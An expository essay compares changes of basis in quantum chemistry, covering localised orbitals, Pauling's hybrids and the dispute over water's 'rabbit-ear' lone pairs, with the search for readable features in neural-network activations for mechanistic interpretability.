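# Choice of basis: localised orbitals in chemistry and readable features in neural networks

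## Orbitals, activations and the idea of a basis

A basis is a set of directions from which one can build every vector in a space, so that each vector can be written as a list of coordinates. The same vector has different coordinates in a different basis. Quantum chemists can therefore describe the same molecule with functions that spread over all its atoms or with functions that look like the bonds and lone pairs in a textbook drawing. An artificial neural network holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, and researchers can similarly inspect those numbers one at a time or look for other directions that are easier to interpret. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations of a trained network.

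### A vector and its coordinates

Vectors are objects that one can add together and multiply by numbers. The standard example is an arrow on a sheet of paper. If e₁ and e₂ are unit arrows pointing east and north, then the arrow v that goes 3 units east and 4 units north is v = 3e₁ + 4e₂. Its coordinates, (3, 4), are shorthand for this sum.

Now leave the arrow alone and turn the axes. Let u₁ be the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) and u₂ the unit vector (−0.8, 0.6), again at right angles to each other. To get the coordinate of v along a new axis, multiply the entries pairwise and add, an operation that mathematicians call the inner product. Along u₁ this gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and along u₂ it gives 3 × (−0.8) + 4 × 0.6 = 0. The same arrow now has the coordinates (5, 0). Two more vectors fill out the picture:

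| Vector | Coordinates along e₁, e₂ | Coordinates along u₁, u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| v | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| w | (1, 2) | (2.2, 0.4) |
| e₁ | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |

In both columns, the length of v is 5 and the inner product of v and w is 11. A change of basis that preserves lengths and angles is called a rotation here, even if it includes a reflection. The technical term is an orthogonal transformation for real numbers and a unitary transformation for complex numbers. Suppose a device combines the two coordinates of v using the weights in w. Its output is 11 in both bases, as long as we rewrite the weights along with the vector. Combining the new coordinates (5, 0) with the old weights (1, 2) gives the wrong output, 5.

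Turning the axes made v simpler, since one of its coordinates is now zero, but it made e₁ more complicated, as the bottom row shows. No basis is simple for every vector, so anyone who calls one basis more readable than another has to say for which vectors.

### Wavefunctions and orbitals

In quantum mechanics, a wavefunction describes the state of a molecule's electrons. It is a function of the positions and spins of all the electrons at once (spin is a property with two possible values, up and down), and its squared magnitude gives the probability of finding the electrons in a given arrangement. Functions are vectors because they can be added and scaled. The inner product of two functions is the integral of their product over all space, with one replaced by its complex conjugate if they are complex.

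An orbital is a wavefunction for a single electron. Chemists approximate a many-electron wavefunction by filling a set of orbitals with at most two electrons each, and two electrons in the same orbital must have opposite spins. The Pauli principle requires the many-electron wavefunction to change sign when two electrons trade places. The simplest wavefunction that can be built from the occupied orbitals and obeys this rule is a Slater determinant.

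G. N. Lewis proposed in 1916 that a chemical bond is a pair of electrons shared by two atoms. Hiberty and Braïda's *Pleading for a Dual Molecular-Orbital/Valence-Bond Culture* recounts how Heitler and London gave this idea a quantum form for the hydrogen molecule in 1927, and how Linus Pauling, John Slater and others extended it to larger molecules as valence-bond theory. According to History of Information's *Linus Pauling Promulgates Six Rules for the Shared Electron Bond*, Pauling's 1931 rules included that each of the two atoms contributes one unpaired electron, that the spins must be opposed, and that a pair once formed takes part in no further bonds. At about the same time, Friedrich Hund and Robert Mulliken developed molecular orbital theory, in which electrons occupy orbitals that extend over the whole molecule. Hiberty and Braïda report that chemists were slow to accept these orbitals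 because they seemed alien to everything chemists had thought about bonds.

A molecular orbital calculation usually produces canonical orbitals. The calculation treats each electron as moving in the averaged field of the others, and the Fock operator expresses this problem mathematically. Canonical orbitals diagonalise the operator, which means that it multiplies each of them by a number, the orbital's energy. They reflect the symmetry of the molecule, so they usually spread over all of it. Methane, CH₄, has four equivalent carbon–hydrogen bonds, but none of its occupied canonical orbitals corresponds to a single bond.

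Chemists get localised orbitals by rotating the occupied canonical orbitals until each is as compact as a chosen criterion allows. Hiberty and Braïda describe one such criterion, minimal repulsion between electron pairs. The resulting orbitals are either lone pairs on one atom or bonds between two atoms, and the rotation leaves the Slater determinant unchanged.

### Pauling's four hybrids

The best-known change of basis in chemistry concerns a single carbon atom. In methane, carbon has four equal bonds at 109.5° to one another. Carbon forms bonds with four orbitals of its outer shell: one spherical s orbital and three p orbitals, pₓ, p_y and p_z, which lie along perpendicular axes. If each orbital formed its own bond, three bonds would be at right angles and the fourth would be weaker, with no particular direction.

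Pauling had been stuck on this. In December 1930, according to the chronology of his life at Oregon State University, he found that the equations became manageable if he assumed that carbon's orbitals fall off with distance from the nucleus in much the same way. The best bonding orbitals then came out at 109.47°, the tetrahedral angle. He worked through the night on the calculations. The published construction is that of Pauling (1931), in *The nature of the chemical bond*, and the mixtures now go by the name of hybrid orbitals. For methane they are the four sp³ hybrids:

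t₁ = ½ (s + pₓ + p_y + p_z)

t₂ = ½ (s + pₓ − p_y − p_z)

t₃ = ½ (s − pₓ + p_y − p_z)

t₄ = ½ (s − pₓ − p_y + p_z)

LibreTexts' *Hybrid Orbitals* derives the coefficients as follows. Four equivalent hybrids must share the s orbital equally, so each gets a quarter of it, and because weights are squares of coefficients, the coefficient of s is ½. The p orbitals enter in proportion to the coordinates of the neighbouring atom that the hybrid points at. Normalisation (the squares in each row must add up to 1) fixes the rest. University of Oxford's *Molecular Orbitals and Molecular Structure* points out that the signs of the p terms are in effect the coordinates of each hybrid, so t₃ has its maximum in the direction −x, +y, −z. The hybrids point to four non-adjacent corners of a cube, which are the corners of a tetrahedron.

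The angle between the hybrids follows from a little trigonometry. If the s orbital has the value 1 in every direction, a p orbital has the value √3 cos θ at an angle θ from its own axis, and a hybrid has the value ½ + (3/2) cos θ. Along its axis the hybrid reaches 2, against about 1.73 for a pure p orbital, so it extends further towards the atom it bonds to. It falls to zero where cos θ = −1/3, at 109.47°, so each hybrid peaks where the other three are zero. Hultgren (1933) derived this as a general property of the strongest bond functions. The derivation is in *The Spark-in-Flame Method of Spectrographic Analysis*, a Caltech thesis whose second part extends Pauling's method.

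The table of plus and minus signs, with its factor of ½, is a rotation like the one in the two-dimensional example, but in four dimensions. It loses no information, because adding all four hybrids and halving the sum returns the s orbital, and other combinations of signs return the p orbitals.

Hybridisation and localisation are different operations, though they are easily confused. Pauling's hybridisation rotates the orbitals of one atom before any bond has formed, whereas localisation rotates the occupied orbitals of a complete molecule. In methane, the hybrids also appear after localisation. Hiberty and Braïda note that the localised orbitals display four sp³ hybrids on the carbon, each linked to the orbital of one hydrogen.

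### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one input. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer whose nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately.

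Not every coordinate in a network is a neuron in this sense. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and layers of neurons then take it in turns to compute something from the stream and add the result back:

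new stream = old stream + output of the layer

At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original encoding and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Even so, a single layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, but no nonlinear function acts on the stream's coordinates in this way.

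Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as deeply linear, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that its updates are only additive. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream at one layer, every later layer computes its update from the altered stream, so the change at the end generally differs from the vector that was added. The objection is sound, and it limits what researchers can predict about interventions. They can still treat each activation as a vector and ask which directions in it are meaningful.

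### Features and distributed computation

A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the input, though usage varies. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for the property itself and calls the direction its representation. The paper models the activation as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of property i and Wᵢ is its direction. This sum has the same form as v = 3e₁ + 4e₂.

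Deciding what should count as a property is harder, and the same paper considers three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. The second, a concept that people understand, is too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold may detect some chemical structure that nobody has yet described. The paper uses the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though it describes this definition as slightly circular.

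Features would be easy to find if each had its own neuron, but networks often use distributed representations instead, an idea with a long history. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts these with local representations, which have one computing element for each thing represented. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many elements represents each thing, and each element helps represent many things. When people call a network's computation distributed, they mean both that one property is spread over many coordinates and that one coordinate serves many properties.

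In a distributed representation, learning about one animal carries over to similar ones. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights attached to the chimpanzee pattern, and because the gorilla pattern shares many of its active units, the network's predictions about gorillas change too. With one unit per animal, this generalisation would need an extra mechanism. The drawback of the distributed scheme is that it has no single unit for each animal that a person could name.

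The arrow from the beginning can serve as an example. Suppose part of the residual stream has two coordinates, and that French text pushes the activation along u₁ while computer code pushes it along u₂, each with strength 5. French text then gives (3, 4) and code gives (−4, 3). Both coordinates respond to both properties, and the first one alone goes up for French and down for code, with no obvious meaning. In the basis of u₁ and u₂, the same activations are (5, 0) and (0, 5). So whether a representation is distributed depends on the basis, at least as long as there are no more properties than coordinates. When there are more, they cannot each have their own axis, so researchers use dictionaries with more directions than the space has dimensions. They obtain these with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few dictionary vectors at a time.

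### Readability and learning

A change of basis may make a network's computation easier to read. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the form of a computation that is easiest for people to follow is probably not the form that runs fastest on a computer, so there is reason to look for another. For example, some parts of a transformer copy a token from earlier in the text. In 2021 the group diagnosed copying from the eigenvalues of a product of weight matrices, which are the factors by which the product stretches certain vectors. They had no way to extract features at the time. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, one of the group, describes the same mechanism as a map from a feature for seeing X to a feature for saying X, which most people will find easier to follow.

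Changing the basis does not change the network. The arrow v did not move when its coordinates went from (3, 4) to (5, 0), and a better description of a copying mechanism adjusts no weights. But someone who finds the direction for French usually wants to claim more than a convenient notation. They want to claim that training made French a distinct unit in the network, and that the direction was there before anyone looked for it. Whether that is right depends partly on whether what the network "learned" refers to its outputs, its weights, or the parts into which its computation divides. Even a very readable basis could leave the claim unsupported, and a network could have definite parts that nobody finds readable.

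## Why rotating the orbitals leaves the wavefunction unchanged

Localised and canonical orbitals can give the same wavefunction because of the way a Slater determinant combines them. Two electrons of the same spin are enough to see this. Suppose they occupy two orbitals, a and b, each normalised and with an inner product of zero. The simplest joint wavefunction would be the product a(1)b(2), with electron 1 in a and electron 2 in b. But the Pauli principle requires a change of sign when the electrons trade places, and trading them here gives b(1)a(2), which is a different function altogether. Subtracting the swapped product solves the problem:

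Φ(1, 2) = [a(1)b(2) − b(1)a(2)] / √2

Now rotate the orbitals by an angle θ:

a′ = a cos θ + b sin θ

b′ = −a sin θ + b cos θ

Multiplying out a′(1)b′(2) produces terms in a(1)a(2) and b(1)b(2), where both electrons are in the same orbital. The swapped product b′(1)a′(2) contains the same terms, so they cancel in the subtraction. What remains is the original function multiplied by cos²θ + sin²θ, which equals 1. The plain product a(1)b(2) does change under the rotation, because there is no swapped product to cancel the extra terms. The freedom to choose orbitals therefore comes from the Pauli principle, which requires the subtraction.

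### The general proof

For N electrons, draw up a square table A with one row for each electron and one column for each spin orbital (an orbital together with a spin, up or down). Each entry is the value of that column's spin orbital for that row's electron. The determinant of A is the sum of all products that take one entry from every row and every column, half of them with a minus sign, and the Slater determinant is

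Φ = det(A) / √N!

Exchanging two electrons swaps two rows of the determinant, which reverses its sign, as the Pauli principle requires. If two columns are equal, the determinant is zero, so two electrons cannot occupy the same spin orbital.

Mixing the columns with a unitary matrix U turns A into AU. The proof in *Many-electron wave functions* then needs only the rule that the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants:

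det(AU) = det(A) · det(U)

Because U is unitary, det(U) is a phase, a complex number of magnitude 1. For real orbitals it is +1 or −1. No measurement can detect it, because every predicted quantity combines Φ with its complex conjugate and the phase cancels.

The electron density is the sum of the squared magnitudes of the occupied spin orbitals. Replacing two real orbitals a and b with their normalised sum and difference changes the shape of both orbitals but leaves the density the same at every point, because ½(a + b)² + ½(a − b)² = a² + b². Lehtola, Blockhuys and Van Alsenoy (2019), in *An overview of self-consistent field calculations within finite basis sets*, show this more generally by collecting the coefficients of the occupied orbitals in a matrix C, one for each spin, and forming the density matrix P = CCᵀ. A real rotation U replaces C with CU, so P becomes CUUᵀCᵀ, which equals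 CCᵀ because UUᵀ is the identity. The energy depends on the orbitals only through P, so it doesn't change either. This holds for Hartree–Fock theory, which minimises the energy of a single determinant, and for density functional theory, which calculates part of the energy from the density.

Rotating the orbitals also leaves dipole moments, charge distributions and molecular geometries unchanged, as Stewart (2018) points out in *An examination of the nature of localized molecular orbitals*, although it does change the shapes and energies of individual orbitals. Only the space that the occupied orbitals span matters for the determinant. Koch likewise notes that the usual list of orbitals is only one of many ways to specify that space. The orbitals need not stay at right angles. According to *Slater determinant*, any linear mixing of the orbitals in a closed shell (a set in which each holds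 two electrons) changes the determinant only by a factor, which rescaling removes as long as it is not zero. The advantage of rotations is that they keep the density a plain sum over the orbitals.

### Mixing that does change the wavefunction

The proof covers a single determinant and mixing among its occupied orbitals. Bringing in an empty orbital replaces part of the occupied space, and then the wavefunction and usually the energy change. The hydrogen molecule has one occupied orbital, the bonding orbital ψ₊, which spreads over both atoms, and a matching empty one, the antibonding orbital ψ₋. Loos (2026), in *Many Electrons, One Determinant*, mixes them in opposite senses for the two spins:

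spin up: ψ₊ cos θ + ψ₋ sin θ

spin down: ψ₊ cos θ − ψ₋ sin θ

As θ grows, the two electrons shift towards different atoms. This looks like localisation, but it changes the energy. Near the normal bond length, mixing raises the energy, while once the bond is stretched past a certain point, a little mixing lowers it. A picture of compact orbitals therefore cannot show whether the step that produced them left the wavefunction unchanged.

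The orbitals being mixed must also be equally occupied. Suppose orbital a holds two electrons and orbital b holds one, with spin up. The spin-up electrons fill both orbitals, so mixing a with b leaves their part of the wavefunction unchanged. The spin-down electron occupies only a, so the same mixing moves it partly into b and changes the wavefunction. Rotating the occupied orbitals of each spin separately avoids this.

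More accurate wavefunctions are sums of many determinants. Rotating the orbitals generally changes each determinant, but the sum can stay the same. CASSCF wavefunctions include every way of distributing a given number of electrons over a chosen set of orbitals. Hiberty and Braïda note that rotating those orbitals leaves the total wavefunction unchanged if the weights of the determinants change to match. In the C₂ molecule, they replace a mostly full orbital and a mostly empty one with their sum and difference. The energy stays the same, but the determinants can now be read as a triple bond plus a weak fourth bond.

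### The lone pairs of water

The oxygen atom in water has two bonds and two lone pairs, and there are two popular ways to draw the lone pairs. Here the z axis runs along the molecule's line of symmetry, pointing away from the hydrogens, and the y axis is perpendicular to the plane of the three nuclei. One way uses an orbital n, which lies in the plane and mixes oxygen's s and p_z orbitals, and an orbital p, which is oxygen's p_y orbital.

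The other description uses the sum and difference, h₁ = (n + p)/√2 and h₂ = (n − p)/√2. To find out what these look like, Hiberty, Danovich and Shaik (2015), in *Comment on "Rabbit-ears hybrids, VSEPR sterics, and other orbital anachronisms"*, start from a published composition for n, sp^0.87. The exponent is the ratio of p weight to s weight, so the p character of n is 0.87/1.87, or 46.5%. Taking square roots of the weights gives n = 0.731 s + 0.682 p_z, and the rest is arithmetic:

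| Orbital | s | p_z | p_y | p character | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.731 | 0.682 | 0 | 46.5% | in the plane, away from the hydrogens |
| p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | at right angles to the plane |
| h₁ | 0.517 | 0.482 | 0.707 | 73.3% | 56° above the plane |
| h₂ | 0.517 | 0.482 | −0.707 | 73.3% | 56° below the plane |

The new pairs have about 73% p character, the average of 46.5% and 100%. That makes them sp^2.75, not far from the sp³ hybrids of methane, which have 75%. The p coefficients give the direction of each pair. The tangent of its angle with the plane is 0.707/0.482, so the angle is about 56°. We can check this using the fact that h₁ and h₂ must have an inner product of zero. The angle ω between them therefore satisfies 0.267 + 0.733 cos ω = 0, which gives about 111°, twice the angle with the plane. Hiberty and colleagues compare the 56° with the 57° at which two hydrogen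 bonds from neighbouring molecules meet the oxygen.

They also expand the determinant explicitly. Each lone pair holds a spin-up and a spin-down electron, so there are four columns, each a sum or difference of two terms. Multiplying out gives sixteen determinants with a factor of ¼ in front. Twelve contain the same spin orbital twice and vanish. The other four each equal the determinant built from n and p, once the columns are in the same order and the signs are accounted for, so their sum multiplied by ¼ is that same determinant. In terms of the general proof, det(U) is −1 for each spin, and the product of the two is 1, so even the sign stays the same.

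### The rabbit-ears dispute

Chemists call h₁ and h₂ "rabbit ears". Many textbooks draw water this way because of VSEPR (valence shell electron pair repulsion), a rule of thumb that predicts molecular shapes by assuming that electron pairs around an atom keep apart. In *Rabbit-ears hybrids, VSEPR sterics, and other orbital anachronisms* (2014), Clauss, Nelsen and colleagues want to remove the picture from introductory courses. Their co-author Frank Weinhold is known for natural bond orbitals, which are one-atom and two-atom orbitals chosen to hold as close to two electrons each as possible. For water, these include n and p. An appendix to the paper criticises a textbook by Shaik and Hiberty, who wrote a reply with Danovich.

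In the appendix, Clauss and colleagues assumed that n is an sp² hybrid, with 67% p character, and calculated that the ears would have 83% p character, well above the 75% of sp³. Hiberty and colleagues objected that the assumption was wrong, citing a p character of 46.5% for n from a book chapter by Landis and Weinhold, two of Clauss's co-authors. The main text of Clauss and colleagues' paper gives n 49.3% p character, which would put the ears at about 74.7%, almost exactly sp³.

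The critics also argue from symmetry. Reflection in the plane of the molecule leaves n unchanged and reverses the sign of p, but it turns one rabbit ear into the other. Clauss and colleagues hold that each proper lone pair must respect the molecule's symmetry, as n and p do. Hiberty and colleagues answer that only the total wavefunction has to. They add that the natural bond orbitals for water's two O–H bonds fail the same test, because the symmetry of the molecule exchanges them. The critics accept those orbitals, so they can hardly reject the rabbit ears for failing it.

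Critics of the rabbit-ear lone pairs also cite spectra, which show two different ionisation energies for the lone pairs, whereas the ears have equal orbital energies. But an ionisation energy is the difference in energy between a state of the molecule and a state of its ion, and either set of orbitals can describe both states.

A fourth objection is that the equivalence holds only in crude theories. Clauss and colleagues calculated that the Fock matrix element between the two ears, which measures how strongly the Fock operator couples them, is −108 kilocalories per mole. They argued that only a very simple model could ignore a number of that size. But the equivalence does not depend on ignoring it. In the basis of n and p, the relevant block of the Fock matrix has their orbital energies, ε(n) and ε(p), on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the basis of the ears, both diagonal entries equal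 the average of these energies, and the off-diagonal entry is half their difference, [ε(n) − ε(p)]/2. The −108 is therefore half the energy gap between n and p. As Loos shows, rotating the occupied orbitals changes the matrix elements of the Fock operator but not the operator. The sum of the diagonal entries also stays constant. Hiberty and colleagues point out that the natural bond orbitals of the O–H bonds have a non-zero coupling too.

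The objection that I think Hiberty and colleagues answer least well is about core electrons.

Clauss and colleagues observe that the same mathematics would let one mix an inner-shell orbital with a valence orbital until the two had equal energies, yet nobody would call core and valence electrons equivalent. Hiberty and colleagues call this a strawman, since no chemist would make such a mixture. That is true, but the invariance proof permits the mixture just as it permits the rabbit ears, so any reason to prefer one to the other has to come from outside the proof.

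Clauss and colleagues look for such reasons in chemical behaviour. In compounds with two linked sulfur atoms, X–S–S–X, the two S–X bonds are twisted about 90° relative to each other. If the lone pairs were bulky ears that repelled one another, they would expect a twist of 180°, and if attraction between an ear and the neighbouring S–X bond dominated, about 60°. The in-plane and out-of-plane pairs lead directly to 90°. This is a good argument against reasoning from a picture of rabbit ears, but not against using the ears as a basis, because a full calculation gives the same twist with either set. Hiberty and colleagues themselves prefer n and p for furan, a ring in which one of oxygen's lone pairs interacts with the electrons of the double bonds.

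The critics, Clauss, Ayoub and colleagues, responded again in *Rabbit Ears Concepts of Water Lone Pairs*. They have "no quibble" with the expansion of the determinant and accept the figure of 46.5%, but they defend n and p on two other grounds. One is that natural bond orbitals are derived from the electron density matrix by maximising occupancy, so there is a best set, and a program can calculate how much occupancy any other choice of hybrids loses. They are right that a criterion can single out one basis. But rotating n and p into each other leaves their combined occupancy unchanged, for the same reason that it leaves the sum of their orbital energies unchanged. The criterion picks out n and p only because it considers each orbital's occupancy separately.

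Their other reason concerns the direction of hydrogen bonds. They calculated the best angle of approach for a hydrogen fluoride molecule bonding to water. The angle rises as the molecules come together but reaches only about 40° from the plane, well short of 56°. They also mention potassium oxalate monohydrate, a crystal in which the hydrogen bonds around water lie in a plane. So the agreement between 56° and 57° is not a general rule, and a water molecule's surroundings evidently have a large effect on where its hydrogen bonds point.

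Some evidence does not depend on the choice of orbitals. Hiberty and Braïda calculated the regions of space most likely to contain exactly one pair of electrons. They used a Hartree–Fock wavefunction written in canonical orbitals and still found two equivalent lone-pair regions shaped like rabbit ears. This supports using the ears to picture where electron pairs are likely to be, but not as a guide to every property of the molecule.

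### Hybrids, localised orbitals and valence-bond wavefunctions

The invariance proof applies directly only to localised orbitals, although hybrids like those of methane also appear in Pauling's theory of the atom and in valence-bond calculations.

Pauling's four sp³ hybrids span the same space as the original s and p orbitals, so the two sets are interchangeable as building blocks for a molecular calculation. But one electron in each hybrid describes an atom prepared for bonding, not the lowest state of an isolated carbon atom. That state has two electrons in the s orbital and two in the p orbitals, so it does not meet the condition of equal occupation.

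A valence-bond wavefunction is a different approximation. Hiberty and Braïda write it as a weighted sum of structures:

Ψ = c₁Φ₁ + c₂Φ₂ + …

Each structure corresponds to a way of drawing the molecule, such as one with a covalent bond or one with a pair of ions. In the version they describe, each orbital involved in bonding sits strictly on one atom. Orbitals on neighbouring atoms overlap, so they are not at right angles. The calculation finds the structure weights that give the lowest energy.

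The hydrogen molecule shows why no rotation leads from a single determinant to a wavefunction of this kind. Let φ_A and φ_B be the orbitals of the two atoms. When the atoms are far apart, the bonding orbital is (φ_A + φ_B)/√2, and putting both electrons in it gives, as Loos writes out,

½ [φ_A(1)φ_B(2) + φ_B(1)φ_A(2) + φ_A(1)φ_A(2) + φ_B(1)φ_B(2)]

The first two terms are covalent, with one electron on each atom. The last two are ionic, with both electrons on the same atom, and they make up half of the wavefunction however far apart the atoms are. The energy is therefore too high by U/2, where U is the repulsion between two electrons on one atom. Heitler and London's 1927 valence-bond function contains only the covalent terms and correctly describes two separate hydrogen atoms. Rotating the occupied orbitals cannot remove the ionic terms, because there is only one occupied orbital for each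 spin, and a rotation can only multiply that orbital by a phase.

The two approaches give more similar results as the calculations improve. For the eight valence electrons of methane, Hiberty and Braïda count 1,764 configurations in a full CASSCF calculation and the same number of structures in the corresponding valence-bond calculation. The resulting wavefunctions are nearly equivalent. They also cite a 1988 valence-bond calculation by Gerratt and colleagues, who let the orbitals of methane take whatever form gave the lowest energy for a single configuration. This produced four equivalent sp³ hybrids, each paired with a hydrogen orbital. Localising the occupied orbitals of methane's Slater determinant gives much the same picture, but those hybrids are one of many choices that give the same energy, whereas the valence-bond hybrids resulted from minimising the energy.

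## How chemists choose a localised basis, and when none exists

Rotating the occupied orbitals of a Slater determinant does not change the determinant, so a chemist who wants one particular set has to add a criterion, a formula that gives every set of orbitals a score. A program then rotates the orbitals to improve the score. The common criteria agree on most single bonds but not on double bonds.

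### Three ways to score a set of orbitals

The Foster–Boys criterion, from 1960, measures size in space. Write ⟨i|r|i⟩ for the average position of an electron in orbital i, which is the orbital's centre, and ⟨i|r²|i⟩ for its average squared distance from the origin. The program minimises

Σᵢ [⟨i|r²|i⟩ − |⟨i|r|i⟩|²]

Each term is the variance of the electron's position. As GQCG's *Foster-Boys localization* points out, rotating the orbitals does not change the sum of the first terms, so minimising the total variance is equivalent to maximising Σᵢ |⟨i|r|i⟩|², the sum of the squared distances of the centres from the origin. In effect, this pushes the centres as far apart as possible.

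Edmiston and Ruedenberg proposed in 1963 to maximise the repulsion between two electrons in the same orbital:

Σᵢ ∫∫ |φᵢ(r₁)|² (1/|r₁ − r₂|) |φᵢ(r₂)|² dr₁ dr₂

The total repulsion over all pairs of orbitals, including each orbital with itself, is fixed, so raising the self-repulsion lowers the repulsion between different orbitals, which is the criterion that Hiberty and Braïda describe. Maximising the self-repulsion takes a lot of computation. According to Marzari, Mostofi and colleagues (2012), in *Maximally localized Wannier functions*, the effort grows with the fourth power of the number of orbitals, compared with the square for Foster–Boys. An approximation described in Q-Chem's *Orbital Localization* (2025) reduces the fourth power to the cube.

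Pipek and Mezey (1989) counted atoms instead of measuring distances. If Qᵢᴬ is the share of orbital i that sits on atom A, their criterion maximises

Σᵢ Σ_A (Qᵢᴬ)²

Each orbital's shares add up to 1, so an orbital on a single atom contributes 1, an orbital split evenly between two atoms contributes ½, and an orbital spread evenly over n atoms contributes 1/n.

The weak point of Pipek and Mezey's method is that it divides orbitals among atoms using Mulliken charges, which depend heavily on the basis set, the functions from which the program builds its orbitals. Knizia (2013), in *Intrinsic atomic orbitals*, lists the Mulliken charge of the carbon in methane as −0.98, +0.05 and +0.61 in three different basis sets. To fix this, he adjusts the tabulated orbitals of free atoms so that they reproduce the occupied molecular orbitals exactly. With these intrinsic atomic orbitals, the carbon's charge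 stays between −0.49 and −0.52 in five basis sets. He then finds intrinsic bond orbitals with a criterion like Pipek and Mezey's, but with the fourth power of the charges instead of the square. The localised orbitals may be less sensitive than the charges, since *Theory and applications of generalized Pipek--Mezey Wannier functions* (2016) reports that various other ways of dividing the charge give similar orbitals.

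Natural bond orbitals, which Clauss and colleagues defended in the dispute over water's lone pairs, come from a program that, in Knizia's account, builds its own atomic orbitals through a complicated series of transformations and then compares the wavefunction with every possible Lewis structure. This assumes that a good Lewis structure exists. The resulting bonds and lone pairs usually hold slightly fewer than two electrons, with the remainder in orbitals that the Lewis structure leaves empty, so natural bond orbitals are not exactly a rotation of the occupied orbitals. Intrinsic bond orbitals are an exact rotation and use no Lewis structure. For diborane, B₂H₆, they give two bonds that each join three atoms with one electron pair, which a conventional Lewis structure cannot show.

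### Two sites

Take two sites on a line, at −1 and +1, with one orbital on each, L and R. The two orbitals have no overlap and the same width. Their combinations ψ₊ = (L + R)/√2 and ψ₋ = (L − R)/√2 are both filled, as they would be for two neighbouring helium atoms. Rotate them by an angle θ:

a = ψ₊ cos θ + ψ₋ sin θ

b = −ψ₊ sin θ + ψ₋ cos θ

Both ψ₊ and ψ₋ are centred at 0, halfway between the sites. The matrix element ⟨ψ₊|x|ψ₋⟩ is ½(−1 − 1) = −1, so the centre of a is 2 sin θ cos θ × (−1) = −sin 2θ, and the centre of b is +sin 2θ. The Foster–Boys sum of squared centres is therefore 2 sin²(2θ). For Pipek–Mezey, the shares of a on the two sites are ½(1 + sin 2θ) and ½(1 − sin 2θ), and b has the same shares with the sites swapped. The sum of the four squared shares is 1 + sin²(2θ).

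| θ | Centres of a and b | Foster–Boys sum | Pipek–Mezey sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15° | −0.5, +0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 30° | −0.87, +0.87 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 45° | −1, +1 | 2 | 2 |

Both sums are largest at 45°, where a is L and b is −R, so each orbital is confined to one site. The sums reach the same maximum at 135°, where the orbitals are the same except for their order and signs.

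### The double bond

Ethylene, C₂H₄, is a flat molecule with a double bond between its carbons. In the usual textbook picture, one of the bond's electron pairs occupies a σ orbital along the line between the carbons, and the other occupies a π orbital, which lies above and below the plane and has opposite signs on the two sides. The Foster–Boys criterion instead gives two "banana bonds", one arching above the plane and one below. They are the normalised combinations σ + π and σ − π, as *Comparison of localization procedures for applications in crystal embedding* notes. Edmiston–Ruedenberg also gives banana bonds, whereas Pipek–Mezey keeps the σ and π orbitals separate.

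The algebra of the two sites explains why. Let z be the height above the plane. The σ and π orbitals are both centred at z = 0, but the matrix element d = ⟨σ|z|π⟩ is not zero. Rotating them by θ moves one centre up and the other down by d sin(2θ), so the Foster–Boys sum is 2d² sin²(2θ), which is again largest at 45°.

Reflection in the molecular plane leaves σ unchanged and reverses π, so the two have no cross term on any atom. Mixing them therefore only averages their shares on each atom, which cannot increase the sum of squares that Pipek–Mezey maximises. If σ and π both sat half on each carbon, all mixtures would score the same. In a real molecule σ extends slightly onto the hydrogens, which is enough to favour the unmixed pair. The same symmetry separates the lone pairs in Knizia's calculation on acrylic acid, where the four lone pairs of the two oxygens come out as two sp hybrids and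 two p orbitals, like n and p in water rather than rabbit ears.

The criteria differ more in larger molecules. For benzene, a ring of six carbons, Marzari and colleagues report that Foster–Boys and Edmiston–Ruedenberg alternate σ bonds with pairs of banana bonds around the ring, while Pipek–Mezey gives six σ orbitals and three π orbitals. In carbon dioxide, which has eight valence electron pairs, Foster–Boys and Edmiston–Ruedenberg also differ from each other. Edmiston–Ruedenberg gives two lone pairs on each oxygen and two banana bonds from the carbon to each oxygen, matching the Lewis structure O=C=O. Foster–Boys gives one lone pair on each oxygen and three banana bonds from the carbon to each oxygen.

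### Diagonalising several matrices at once

Foster–Boys and Pipek–Mezey have the same mathematical form. Let X be the matrix with entries Xᵢⱼ = ⟨i|x|j⟩, where i and j run over the occupied orbitals, and define Y and Z in the same way. The diagonal entries are the coordinates of the orbital centres. A rotation of the orbitals changes the individual entries of each matrix but not the sum of their squares, so increasing the sum of squares on the diagonal decreases the sum off it. Foster–Boys localisation therefore amounts to finding a single rotation that brings X, Y and Z as close to diagonal as possible.

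A single matrix of this kind can always be made exactly diagonal, as X is at 45° in the two-site example, but three generally cannot all be made diagonal in the same basis. Multiplying a function by x and then by y gives the same result as multiplying in the opposite order, but X and Y describe only what happens within the occupied space. Multiplying an occupied orbital by x moves part of it out of that space, and once that part is discarded, the order matters. Marzari and colleagues therefore describe the localised orbitals as the best compromise between the three directions.

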